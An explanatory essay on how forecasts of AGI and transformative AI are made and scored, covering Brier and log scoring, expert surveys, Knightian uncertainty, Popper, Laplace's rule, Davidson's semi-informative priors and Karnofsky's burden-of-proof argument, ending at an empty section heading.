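# Speculative forecasts of transformative AI: how they have fared and whether they are worth making

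## Forecasts, scenarios and speculation, and how a prediction is scored

Researchers and commentators have predicted the arrival of human-level artificial intelligence since the 1950s, when the field began. Some give a year or a probability, some extrapolate a trend, and some write long stories about the near future. Most of these predictions concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the breadth of human ability, or its effects on work, science and politics. Many of the older dates passed without human-level AI arriving, and people still disagree about whether anyone can make such predictions responsibly.

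Predictions about transformative AI differ in what they specify. One forecast in the annual State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) reads, in full, "AGI 2027." The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that some experts believe an explosion of capabilities will follow if AI improves the development of AI systems. This claim describes a mechanism but gives no date, whereas "AGI 2027" gives a date and almost no other content. Someone could find the mechanism sound while rejecting every proposed year, or guess the year correctly without understanding why.

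### Kinds of statement about the future

A forecast, in the strict sense, is a claim about the future with a probability, a date and resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for deciding whether it came true. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) contains a good example. The institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry figures and superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments). It asked them when an AI model would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave a 50% chance that this would happen in 2030 or earlier. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, maintains the benchmark used to resolve the question, so the panel won't have to judge the result itself.

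A projection is conditional. Climate scientists have had to be careful about this, and the IPCC (2007), the United Nations' climate panel, defines a projection as a model-derived estimate of one element of a larger system. The IPCC (2018) adds that a climate projection rests on assumptions about society and technology that may never come to pass. METR's benchmark supplies an AI example. JLW Newsletter's *AI Forecasting* gives METR's finding as a doubling, every seven months, of the length of task that AI can handle. In April 2026 the best figure at 80% success was 1.5 hours. Suppose the same doubling rate holds at that success level. Then the end of December, 8.4 months on, should bring 1.5 × 2^(8.4/7), or about 3.4 hours. That is a projection, good only if the doubling continues. The panel's median expert, asked for the longest such task by the end of 2026, also answered 3.4 hours, and that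 is a forecast, because it is what the expert expects. In the words of the IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, a projection turns into a forecast once someone brands it "most likely". (By 8 May METR had already measured 3 hours 6 minutes, which left more than seven months for the remaining eighteen minutes.)

A scenario is a detailed story of one possible future. It has to be coherent and plausible, but it need not be probable, and its author assigns it no likelihood. *AI 2027*, a narrative of AI rapidly overtaking its makers, is a scenario despite its title; 2027 was its authors' single most likely year, and their medians were later. *Dream machine* (2026), a book on AI and the creative economy, separates dated predictions, which a reader in 2030 should be able to grade fairly precisely, from a chapter of looser scenarios, each of which has to start from a number, source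 or argument elsewhere in the book.

Speculation differs from all of these in its evidence. Whatever its form, it is reasoning from assumptions with little or no evidence behind them, put forward as possible or plausible. The claim about an explosion of capabilities began as speculation, and part of it is now less speculative. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents take on longer research tasks than they did in January and succeed at them more often. It also warns that the overall pace of progress probably won't match those measurements, because whatever resists automation becomes the bottleneck. So there is evidence for some acceleration, but much less for an explosion. A speculation with a probability and a date is also a forecast, and anyone can score it, however weak the reasoning behind it.

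Hype is harder to define, because writers use the word to mean different things. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), a philosophical paper, takes it to mean "the misrepresentation and overinflation of AI capabilities and performance". *Beyond the AI Hype*, by the European think tank CFG, found other meanings in the literature, including intense enthusiasm and any claim about AI's performance that lacks rigorous support. The definition affects which statements count as hype. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman spoke of "the AGI era". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. The model did perform strongly, scoring 62.7% in the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3,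 a benchmark in which a system must work out the goals of unfamiliar environments. Huang's statement is hype if the word means a claim without rigorous support, but nobody can tell whether it misrepresents anything until he explains what he meant.

Some statements fit none of these kinds well. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* that it is "making strong progress toward creating an automated AI researcher by March of 2028." This gives a date but no probability, and it is as much a plan as a prediction, since OpenAI is doing the work itself. *Built for broad benefit* describes the same target as an "internal belief" that AI systems "may" by then do a significant fraction of the company's research alongside its staff. It would be hard to show that belief wrong. By its own measurements, OpenAI has met a target of this type before. In September 2026 it announced that it had an automated "research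 intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

### What would count as AGI

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cites a survey from two decades ago that collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence, and argues that a single system can pass one definition of AGI and fail another. Below, AGI means AI that performs most economically valuable work at or above human level, unless a source sets its own definition. In the RAND think tank's study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same wording, which they say is similar to that in OpenAI's charter.

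The big surveys of AI researchers use another term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023. They defined HLMI as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They also asked about the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. They fitted a probability curve to each person's estimates and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for full automation of labour.

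The definitions hardly differ, so they are unlikely to explain the whole 69-year gap. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they do not know its cause. They write that if the two terms describe the same event, the difference seems to come from how they framed the question. Sarma and colleagues say the date for full automation is later because it requires economic deployment as well as capability. But Grace and colleagues had asked respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, though some may have ignored the instruction.

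An older survey isolates the effect of the threshold better. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 when AI would be able to automate given shares of the tasks that humans do for pay. The median forecast gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to automate 90% of these tasks within 25 years and 99% within 50 years, so raising the threshold by nine percentage points doubled the forecast time.

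People who repeat a forecast can also drop the conditions attached to its date. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel used a demanding definition of AGI: a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, *if so*, a median year of 2050. Someone who holds both opinions gives AGI only a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), so their even-odds date is later, between 2050 and 2065.

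Other definitions are not based on jobs. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, compares AI with a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains, using adapted psychological tests. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory a clear weakness. Transformative AI, a term from the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky, means AI of any design that causes a change in society comparable to the Industrial Revolution. That change could come long after the capability exists. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a system first exists, when it is deployed and when it transforms society. They observe that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

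### Scoring a forecast

Suppose a forecaster, Ana, gave probabilities for five events, and the year is now over. The events are invented.

| Event | Ana's probability | Happened? | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leading lab releases a new flagship model | 90% | yes | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| A certain parliament passes an AI law | 70% | yes | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| An AI system wins a certain chess-boxing title | 60% | no | 0.36 | 0.92 |
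| A carmaker sells a car with no steering wheel | 20% | no | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| A large chatbot company goes bankrupt | 5% | yes | 0.90 | 3.00 |
| Average | | | 0.28 | 0.92 |

The Brier penalty is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where an event that happened counts as 1 and one that did not counts as 0. For the AI law it is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. The Brier score is the average of these penalties. The logarithmic penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that Ana gave to what actually happened, which for the AI law is −ln 0.7 = 0.36. Lower is better for both. Anyone who answers 50% to every question gets 0.25 and 0.69. Ana did worse because of her forecast about the bankruptcy; on the other four events her Brier score is 0.125.

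The logarithmic rule penalizes a forecaster much more heavily than the Brier rule when an event she called nearly impossible happens. If Ana had given the bankruptcy 1% instead of 5%, her Brier penalty would have risen from 0.90 to 0.98, but her logarithmic penalty would have risen from 3.0 to 4.6. At 0%, her logarithmic penalty would have been infinite. Under both rules, she minimizes her expected penalty by stating the probability she believes. For example, if she believes the probability is *q* and states *p*, her expected Brier penalty is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* = *q*.

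A good score takes two abilities, calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as their stated probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. Discrimination is giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not. A second forecaster, Ben, gives 60% to all five events. Three of them happened, so he is perfectly calibrated on this set. His Brier score of 0.24 is better than Ana's, but his forecasts don't show which events are more likely. Ana discriminates a little, with an average of 55% on the events that happened and 40% on the others. Five forecasts are far too few to judge either of them. AI forecasters face a similar shortage, and Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

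Scoring a forecast this way requires a probability and an agreed outcome, and "AGI 2027" includes neither. AGI as Huang uses the term had arrived before 2027 began, while the median expert expects AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it to take decades. A friendly judge and a hostile one could therefore honestly give the forecast opposite grades.

The State of AI Report grades its own predictions in public, which most forecasters don't do. Of 69 predictions since 2018, it counts 33 hits, 23 misses and 13 partial successes. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partials. Some predictions were easy to score, such as the one that ASML, which makes machines for chip factories, would reach a market value of $500 billion, when it stood at about $165 billion. Others were harder. The prediction that deep learning would continue to dominate discussion without major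 alternatives was marked partial, with the comment "Yes, but not entirely clear how to evaluate this." Because the predictions come without probabilities, the hit rate can't be used to judge calibration. A rate of 48% is about right for a forecaster who thought each prediction a toss-up, but very poor for one who was sure of them all.

### Confident claims and bold ones

A claim is confident when the forecaster puts nearly all the probability on a few years or on one outcome, and bold when it predicts something that most informed people do not expect. Critics and defenders of AI forecasting often treat confidence and boldness as the same thing.

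The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the AI industry's promises, predicts in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026* that AGI will not come in 2026 or 2027. The prediction was confident but not bold when he wrote it, and he doubted that many people would publicly disagree. It had become bolder by September, when Huang and Brockman were doing so, because a prediction's boldness, unlike its confidence, depends on what other people predict. Marcus's prediction is still compatible with some optimistic ones. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defines AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities and expects it in two to three years, which points to 2028 or 2029.

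The 2023 survey, by contrast, gave a startling outcome a low probability. Its averaged forecast put a 10% chance on HLMI (machines better and cheaper than humans at *every* task) by 2027, only four years later. If 2027 ends without HLMI, the Brier penalty is 0.01. A critic who then writes that AI researchers "predicted" HLMI by 2027 will be wrong, because the forecast gave a 90% chance that it would not arrive by then. When someone flatly predicts a year and the year passes, defenders are also wrong to say it was only ever a possibility, unless the forecaster published the probability beforehand.

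### Accuracy, instruction and consequences

A score measures how accurate a prediction was, but not whether its reasoning taught anyone anything or whether making it did good or harm. The scenarios in *Dream machine* are meant to be instructive, and they aim for predictions that prove "roughly the right shape, badly miscalibrated on timing". Sarma and colleagues make a similar case for policy, arguing that AGI forecasts can help people prepare for contingencies without first agreeing how probable they are, as defence planners already do. The consequences of a prediction need separate attention because they begin as soon as people believe it, long before its date. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* argues that people who pass on exaggerated claims help to create false beliefs about what present systems can do. If those beliefs lead someone to trust a system with work it cannot do, the harm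 remains even if AGI arrives on the predicted date.

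## Can an event without precedent be given a probability?

Anyone can calculate a Brier score once the outcome is known, even if the forecaster chose the number arbitrarily. People who have to act before then need some other reason to take the number seriously. Sceptics argue that no such reason exists for AGI, and that probabilities for it should therefore carry no weight. They hold that a probability is useful to other people only if it rests on the frequency of similar past events, a tested theory, or the judgement of someone with a good record on similar questions. Nobody has built AGI, so there are no frequencies to use. There is also no tested theory of what building it takes, and no forecaster has a record of predicting similar events.

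The fullest version of the argument is in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), two Princeton computer scientists who later wrote "AI as Normal Technology". They discuss the probability that AI will wipe out humanity, and only some of what they say applies to the date of AGI.

### Past cases, theories and track records

A car insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. The estimate might shift by 20% depending on which drivers it chooses, but that is accurate enough for insurance. Political events are harder to estimate this way. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research gave superforecasters their name, has argued that even a Greek exit from the eurozone, which had no exact precedent, belonged to wider classes such as negotiation failures and forced currency conversions. Narayanan and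 Kapoor accept that uniqueness comes in degrees, but they consider extinction by AI far more unusual than anything Tetlock had in mind. Forecasters have compared it to animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these cases bears on whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases, as it does for asteroids. No one has seen a civilisation-ending impact, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from how the frequency of impacts varies with their energy. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. This works because the system is purely physical. For AGI, some forecasters assume that a machine would need about as much computation as a human brain, and then guess how much that is.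 Narayanan and Kapoor consider these assumptions much less reliable than those behind the asteroid estimates.

That leaves the forecaster's own judgement. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another about existential risks. The median expert still put extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record can't settle who is right, because scoring rules barely penalize exaggerating a tiny risk. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never goes below 1%. A judge would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule, or a trillion under the Brier rule, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster came out ahead. Under the Brier rule, the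 penalty for giving a one-in-a-million event a 1% chance is 0.0001 when the event doesn't happen. The penalty for giving an event a 60% chance when it doesn't happen is 0.36, as much as 3,600 of those exaggerations.

This argument is strong for extinction but weak for the date of AGI. Forecasters commonly give AGI a 20%, 50% or 80% chance within some decades, and a scoring rule penalizes errors in that range. A few dozen questions are enough to expose a forecaster whose "80%" events happen half the time. Forecasts of AGI dates are hard to assess because few relevant questions have resolved, and skill on short-range questions may not transfer to long-range ones.

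Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the extinction figures are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. The scoring rules may raise the figures further. A forecaster who is undecided between several values minimises her expected penalty by reporting their mean. If she finds 0.01%, 0.1% and 10% equally credible, she should report about 3.4%, although her middle value is 0.1%.

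Even so, they conclude only that governments should not restrict AI development based on these numbers, because a state that limits people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. They don't object to the forecasts as an academic activity, and they think companies may find them helpful. They also largely agree with the blogger Scott Alexander, who in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) defends giving probabilities to events that don't repeat, such as a landing on Mars before 2050. They object that the extinction numbers lack evidence, though such evidence could in principle emerge.

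### Knight: risk and uncertainty

Much of this rests on a distinction the economist Knight (1921) drew in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*. He used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they can't. Some probabilities come from calculation, like the chance of rolling a six, and others come from statistics. A champagne maker doesn't know which bottles will burst, but he knows roughly what proportion will, so he can treat the loss as a fixed cost like wages. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory can't use either method. His situation is too unusual for a table of similar cases to guide him, so he forms an estimate, and then a feeling about how far to trust it. Knight thought it badly misleading to treat that feeling as an objective probability.

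A date for AGI is an estimate in this sense. "50% by 2050" differs from a fire-insurance rate because nobody can pool a thousand arrivals of AGI so that the errors cancel. If Knight is right, presenting such a number as a measurement is a mistake.

Knight did not think people should therefore stop using such numbers. In a single case, he wrote, the distinction between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty makes no difference to conduct, because a person acts on an estimate as he would on any other probability. A man who knows only that an urn holds red and black balls must, if he has to bet, treat the colours as equally likely, even though someone who has counted the balls knows that three in four are red. Knight also denied that the boundary is sharp, since nothing is absolutely unique and a loose enough idea of similarity will always produce a class of cases. Even when the cases are too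 different to compare, it may be possible to group one person's past judgements and see how often they were right, as forecasting tournaments now do.

In the same year, John Maynard Keynes went further and held that some probabilities have no numerical value, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*.

### Popper: knowledge nobody has yet

The philosopher Karl Popper made a broader argument against Marxists and others who believed they had found the laws of history. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog essay, summarizes the argument from the preface to his 1957 book *The Poverty of Historicism*. Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and that no one can predict this growth by scientific methods, because anyone who knew today what will be discovered tomorrow would already have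 discovered it. He concluded that no one can predict the future course of history. Masrani (2021), in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, uses this argument against people who base present priorities on the far future.

Popper's argument against historical prediction seems to apply especially well to AGI, which would be a product of new knowledge and would produce more. Popper said that the argument refutes such prediction only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence events. He did not object to economists predicting that certain developments will follow under certain conditions.

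The weak step in Popper's argument is the one about future knowledge. *Popper and the Course of History*, published by Mises Wire, notes that some people early in the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to make a set. Its main objection is that if "future knowledge" means what people will know later and don't know now, then nobody knows it now by definition, but this doesn't stop anyone from correctly predicting what people will later accept as knowledge. A teacher could likewise tell his class that they can't know the answers to questions whose answers they don't know, but this wouldn't show that the exam contains any such questions. The article says it is still a good bet, based on past experience, that unforeseen discoveries will shape the future, whereas Popper thought he had proved it.

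Popper was also criticizing people who claimed to deduce what must happen, which most AI forecasters don't do. Someone who gives AGI a 30% chance by 2036 doesn't claim to know a law that determines the outcome, and may know very little about how anyone would build it. Popper's argument implies that she can't describe the missing discovery, but it doesn't rule out estimating the chance that somebody will make it, just as a publisher can estimate whether there will be a bestseller next year without having to write it.

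Popper also raises a stronger objection. Astronomers can make unconditional predictions of eclipses because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive. Human society is none of these things, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, and the regularities people find in it are usually trends, which can change when the conditions behind them change. METR's doubling in the length of tasks that AI can handle is such a trend. Forecasters who extend it to AGI have to explain why the conditions behind it will last, and the answer depends partly on how much undiscovered knowledge AGI requires. If bigger versions of existing methods would be enough, the forecast is mostly about money and engineering, but if AGI needs a new principle, the trend is little help in predicting when anyone will find it.

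### Bets, ranges and decisions

One reply to the sceptics is that a probability doesn't require frequencies. Suppose Clara will pay up to 30 cents for a ticket that is worth $1 if AGI arrives by the end of 2036 and nothing otherwise. On the betting view, that is what it means for her to give AGI a 30% chance by then. This view constrains probabilities even for one-off events. If Clara would also pay 80 cents for a ticket worth $1 if AGI does *not* arrive by then, she would spend $1.10 on two tickets that together pay exactly $1, so her two probabilities can't both be reasonable.

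But this discipline only makes her consistent. Clara could say 30% and 70%, or 3% and 97%, and no set of bets would guarantee her a loss in either case. The betting view explains what her number means but gives no one else a reason to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor call such numbers "feelings dressed up as numbers", and the betting view doesn't answer this criticism, because it allows a probability to express only a feeling.

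Another reply is to use a range of probabilities instead of a single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) motivates this with a well-known problem by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and many of the same people would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single assignment of probabilities can justify both choices by expected winnings, since the first requires red to be likelier than blue and the second requires the opposite. A range can make sense of them, because red has a chance of one third, blue has a chance somewhere between zero and two thirds, and people dislike betting on unknown odds. The range can be pictured as a committee whose members each hold one precise probability.

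Such a committee can sometimes reach a decision. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent $10 billion of damage if AGI arrives by 2036. On average, it pays for itself if the chance of AGI by then is above 10%. If the members' estimates range from 15% to 50%, they will all approve it without needing to know whose estimate is right. The committee will split if the estimates range from 5% to 50%, and the range gives no further guidance.

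The philosopher Adam Elga thinks such ranges lead people to make bad choices. Suppose David's range for AGI by 2036 runs from 10% to 80%. Someone offers him a bet that wins $15 if AGI comes by then and loses $10 if it doesn't, followed by a second bet with the outcomes swapped. Each bet looks bad to some members of his committee, so he may refuse both, even though accepting both would guarantee him $5. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, replies that Elga has not made his case. A more practical difficulty is that a very wide range may never narrow. If some committee members are so stubborn that no evidence moves them, the range stays as wide as before, however much the others learn. *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability* finds a broader tension between representing ignorance honestly and deciding well. A forecast of "anywhere from 0% to 100%",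 for example, is honest but doesn't help anyone make a decision.

Defenders of numbers also reply that people who refuse to give a probability still act on one. If a minister cares only about expected cost and declines the $1 billion precaution, she is acting as though the chance of AGI by 2036 were below 10%, even if she says the chance is unknowable.

This is right about the decision, but her choice implies only an upper limit on the probability, and that limit depends on the assumed costs and benefits. She may also have declined because she expects better evidence next year or thinks voters would not accept the policy. And choosing an option does not prove that she prefers it. The *Imprecise Probabilities* entry suggests a test. If she were indifferent between two options, a small improvement to one would lead her to choose it, but if she is undecided it may not. So defenders can use the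 implied number to challenge a decision, but not to establish what she believes.

The minister may also be right that she needs more than a bare probability. One commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives the example of an asteroid that people would certainly deflect. The chance of an impact is then close to zero, but someone still has to deflect the asteroid. A forecast about AI likewise includes guesses about what governments and companies will do. For this reason, Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions, such as how a timeline would change under different levels of investment or different diplomatic agreements.

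### Laplace's rule and the choice of trials

Suppose someone has to produce a number for AGI while knowing almost nothing about AI. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for this kind of problem, using the example of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. After *n* trials without a success, the rule gives a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) that the next trial succeeds. This is the same as adding two imaginary trials to the record, one a success and the other a failure, and then taking the proportion of successes. The chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials is

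1 − (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1).

The usual starting date for AI research is 1956, when the field's founding workshop took place at Dartmouth College. That makes 70 years without AGI. If each year is a trial, the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 1 − 71/81, or about 12%.

Years may be the wrong thing to count, because far more people work on AI now than in 1956. If a trial is instead a fixed amount of research, and the next ten years will contain as much research as all the years so far, then *m* equals *n* and the probability is about 50%. This assumption isn't extreme, since any field that has long grown by about 7% a year doubles its accumulated work each decade. At 11% a year, the next decade would contain 1.8 times as much research as the whole past, and the rule would give 65%.

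Each calculation uses the same history, in which AGI has not arrived, but the answer ranges from 12% to 65% depending on what counts as an attempt. This is an example of the reference-class problem. The rule doesn't specify which trials to count, so the forecaster has to decide, and her decision matters more than the formula.

Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to improve on this in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021). He first applied Laplace's rule with years as trials, and got a 20% chance of AGI between 2020 and the end of 2036. Using researcher-years as trials gave 71%. With years as trials, counting from 1800 gave 7%, and counting from 2000, around when as much computation as a brain performs became affordable, gave 43%.

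He then pointed out a worse flaw in Laplace's rule, which is that it gives success a 50% chance on the first trial. Applied in 1956 with each year as a trial, it would have implied a 50% chance of AGI within a year and 91% within ten. Treating each month as a trial raises the ten-year figure to 99%, although nothing about the world has changed. Those odds are unreasonably high for the start of a hugely ambitious research project, and this initial optimism also inflates the later estimates.

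Davidson's remedy is to choose the starting odds deliberately. If the first trial has a chance of 1/*N*, then after *n* failures the next trial has a chance of 1/(*N* + *n*). This assumes one imaginary success, as in Laplace's rule; with more, the estimate would fall more slowly. The chance of AGI within *m* further trials is 1 − (*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1), and Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. The table applies this formula to the ten years from 2026. The right-hand column is based on all past research divided into 70 equal portions, with an assumed 70 more in the next decade.

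| Chance on the first trial | Trials are years (10 more) | Trials are portions of research (70 more) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 12% | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 6% | 29% |
| 1 in 300 | 3% | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 6% |

Davidson based the starting odds on historical comparisons, which Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) lists as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, technologies that transformed work and society, and famous mathematical conjectures. He favoured a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central figure. Counting each year as a trial then gave a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Counting each percentage increase in total researcher-years instead gave 8%, and counting percentage increases in the computation behind the largest AI systems gave 15%. After weighting these approaches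 and assigning an initial 10% chance that AGI is impossible, he settled on 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave 1% to 18% by 2036.

The most useful result is that decades of failure to build AGI are only weak evidence that success is unlikely soon, although people often cite them as a reason to think so. In Davidson's central case, seventy failed years reduce the annual chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. Someone who thought from the start that AGI would take centuries should not be much surprised that it hasn't come yet. A very low probability for the next decade therefore has to rest mainly on the belief that AGI is extremely hard.

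The sceptics are partly right about reference classes. Davidson can't derive a probability from history without making subjective choices, as he acknowledges. But he states those choices, so anyone who rejects 1 in 300 can substitute another figure and see how the result changes. For someone who knows nothing else about AI, his range of 1% to 18% also rules out some views, such as the view that AGI will probably arrive by 2036.

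Few people are in that position now. Davidson deliberately left out any evidence of how close AI is to human abilities. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term probabilities too high, since the best systems were nowhere near AGI. The same omission now probably makes them too low. A calculation that counts only failures treats 2026, the year of OpenAI's automated research intern, the same way as 1957, as another year without AGI.

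### Who has to prove what

A forecaster who starts from low odds needs strong evidence to justify a high probability. In *Forecasting transformative AI: what's the burden of proof?* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, asked how strong that evidence must be. He put the chance that AI would automate the human work that drives scientific and technological progress at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Karnofsky had felt, as many people do, that such claims are too wild to believe without extraordinary arguments. He suggested that this feeling usually reflects a low starting probability, as when a founder says her company will be the next Google and a listener thinks of all the other founders who said so.

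He then looked for the starting probability that would justify the reaction. One way to set it is to count centuries. Karnofsky thought there was a 15% to 30% chance that this is the most important century in history. If humanity has between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in total, a randomly chosen one has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million. Karnofsky answered that ours is not a randomly chosen century, because the world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier history, and serious work on AI began within living memory. He thought 1 in 1,000 was a fairer starting point, but admitted that it was still about a hundred times too low for his claim.

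The record of economic growth is another possible basis for a probability. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, and transformative AI might push growth to 100% a year or more, so the record seems to count against it. Karnofsky replied that growth accelerated over most of history, and that one model extending this acceleration predicts explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. He warned against relying on that model, and conceded that the steadiness of recent growth made him especially sceptical of dates up to 2036.

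Karnofsky's main evidence that the burden of proof is modest is Davidson's report, which gives AGI about a 13% chance by 2060. By Bayes' rule, going from 13% to Karnofsky's 50% takes evidence about seven times as likely if AGI arrives by 2060 as if it doesn't. Going from 1 in 1,000 to 15% would take a ratio of about 176. A factor of seven is substantial, but people often find evidence that strong in ordinary investigations.

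This shows at most that a claim of AGI by 2060 is not absurd. The factor of seven still has to come from evidence about AI, which Karnofsky does not try to supply in his essay. His starting points are also open to the same criticism as Laplace's trials, because he raised the odds for this century from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000 by choosing which centuries to compare it with. His choice is reasonable, but a sceptic could choose differently, and no rule determines which comparison is right.

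Karnofsky also objects more generally to the "too wild" reaction. Somebody will presumably live in the most important century, and a habit of dismissing all grand claims would reliably mislead them. That is true, but a habit of accepting grand claims would mislead people in every other century. It is more sensible to judge such claims by the quality of the arguments, and Karnofsky says much the same when he asks whether his case is better than those of other people who think their cause is hugely important.

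Narayanan and Kapoor argue that whoever wants the government to restrict people's freedom must justify the probability behind the policy. They consider reasons to think the estimates are too low less important, because nobody is using low estimates to justify restrictions. A reader of their essay replied that uncertainty works in both directions. The reader is right, because Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger, which is another prediction about an unprecedented situation. Numbers too uncertain to support a ban are also too uncertain to support the claim that a ban would backfire.

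The burden of proof therefore has to depend on how the forecast will be used. Davidson's 8% probability of AGI by 2036 rests on subjective inputs, but it is enough to justify paying some people to prepare. It would not be enough to justify halting a major industry, because a mistake would do much more harm, and to people who never accepted those inputs.

### AGI without a finishing line

All these calculations assume that AGI either has arrived or has not. A reader commenting on a forum copy of Epoch AI's explainer, *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, doubted that there is a clear first trial, and suggested that a system might have some degree of "AGI-ness" rather than being AGI or not. AI's abilities are uneven, as GPT-5's weak long-term memory showed. A system could do most economically valuable work and still fail at things every adult can do. People would then disagree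 about whether the forecast had come true, even if they had all the facts.

Davidson admits that his method is insensitive to small changes in the definition of AGI, because someone who thinks AGI is like other ambitious technologies will pick about the same starting odds for a slightly easier version of it. Uneven progress across abilities could matter a good deal, though. If AGI required three abilities, each with a 70% chance of arriving by 2036, the chance of having all three by then would be 34% if they were independent, but 70% if the same breakthrough would bring all three. Davidson tested versions of his model in which AGI needs several achievements. They made AGI much less likely in the first decades of research but gave similar results for 2036, because he assumed nothing about how many of the achievements were already complete.

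The usual reply is to forecast narrower milestones, as Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend. Such milestones are not unique or extremely rare, and forecasters can build up a record on them and say in advance what would count. But a precise milestone may no longer be the thing people cared about. In 2024 the forecasting site Metaculus had a question on whether machines would match human intelligence before 2040, with intelligence defined by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. More than 1,300 forecasters together put the chance at 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that estimate, but they thought exam results so uninformative about real work that the forecast had little meaning for policy.

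They would rather see forecasts of how AI changes the way people do their jobs or affects the labour market, though they accept that these are harder to define and measure. METR's eight-hour software tasks lie somewhere between an exam and a job. A forecaster can give a probability for such a milestone and find out within a few years whether she was right. But she can't derive the chance of AGI from it unless she also estimates how likely AGI is once AI can do those tasks, and that estimate is as hard to test as a direct forecast of AGI.

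## The record of long-range technology forecasts in general

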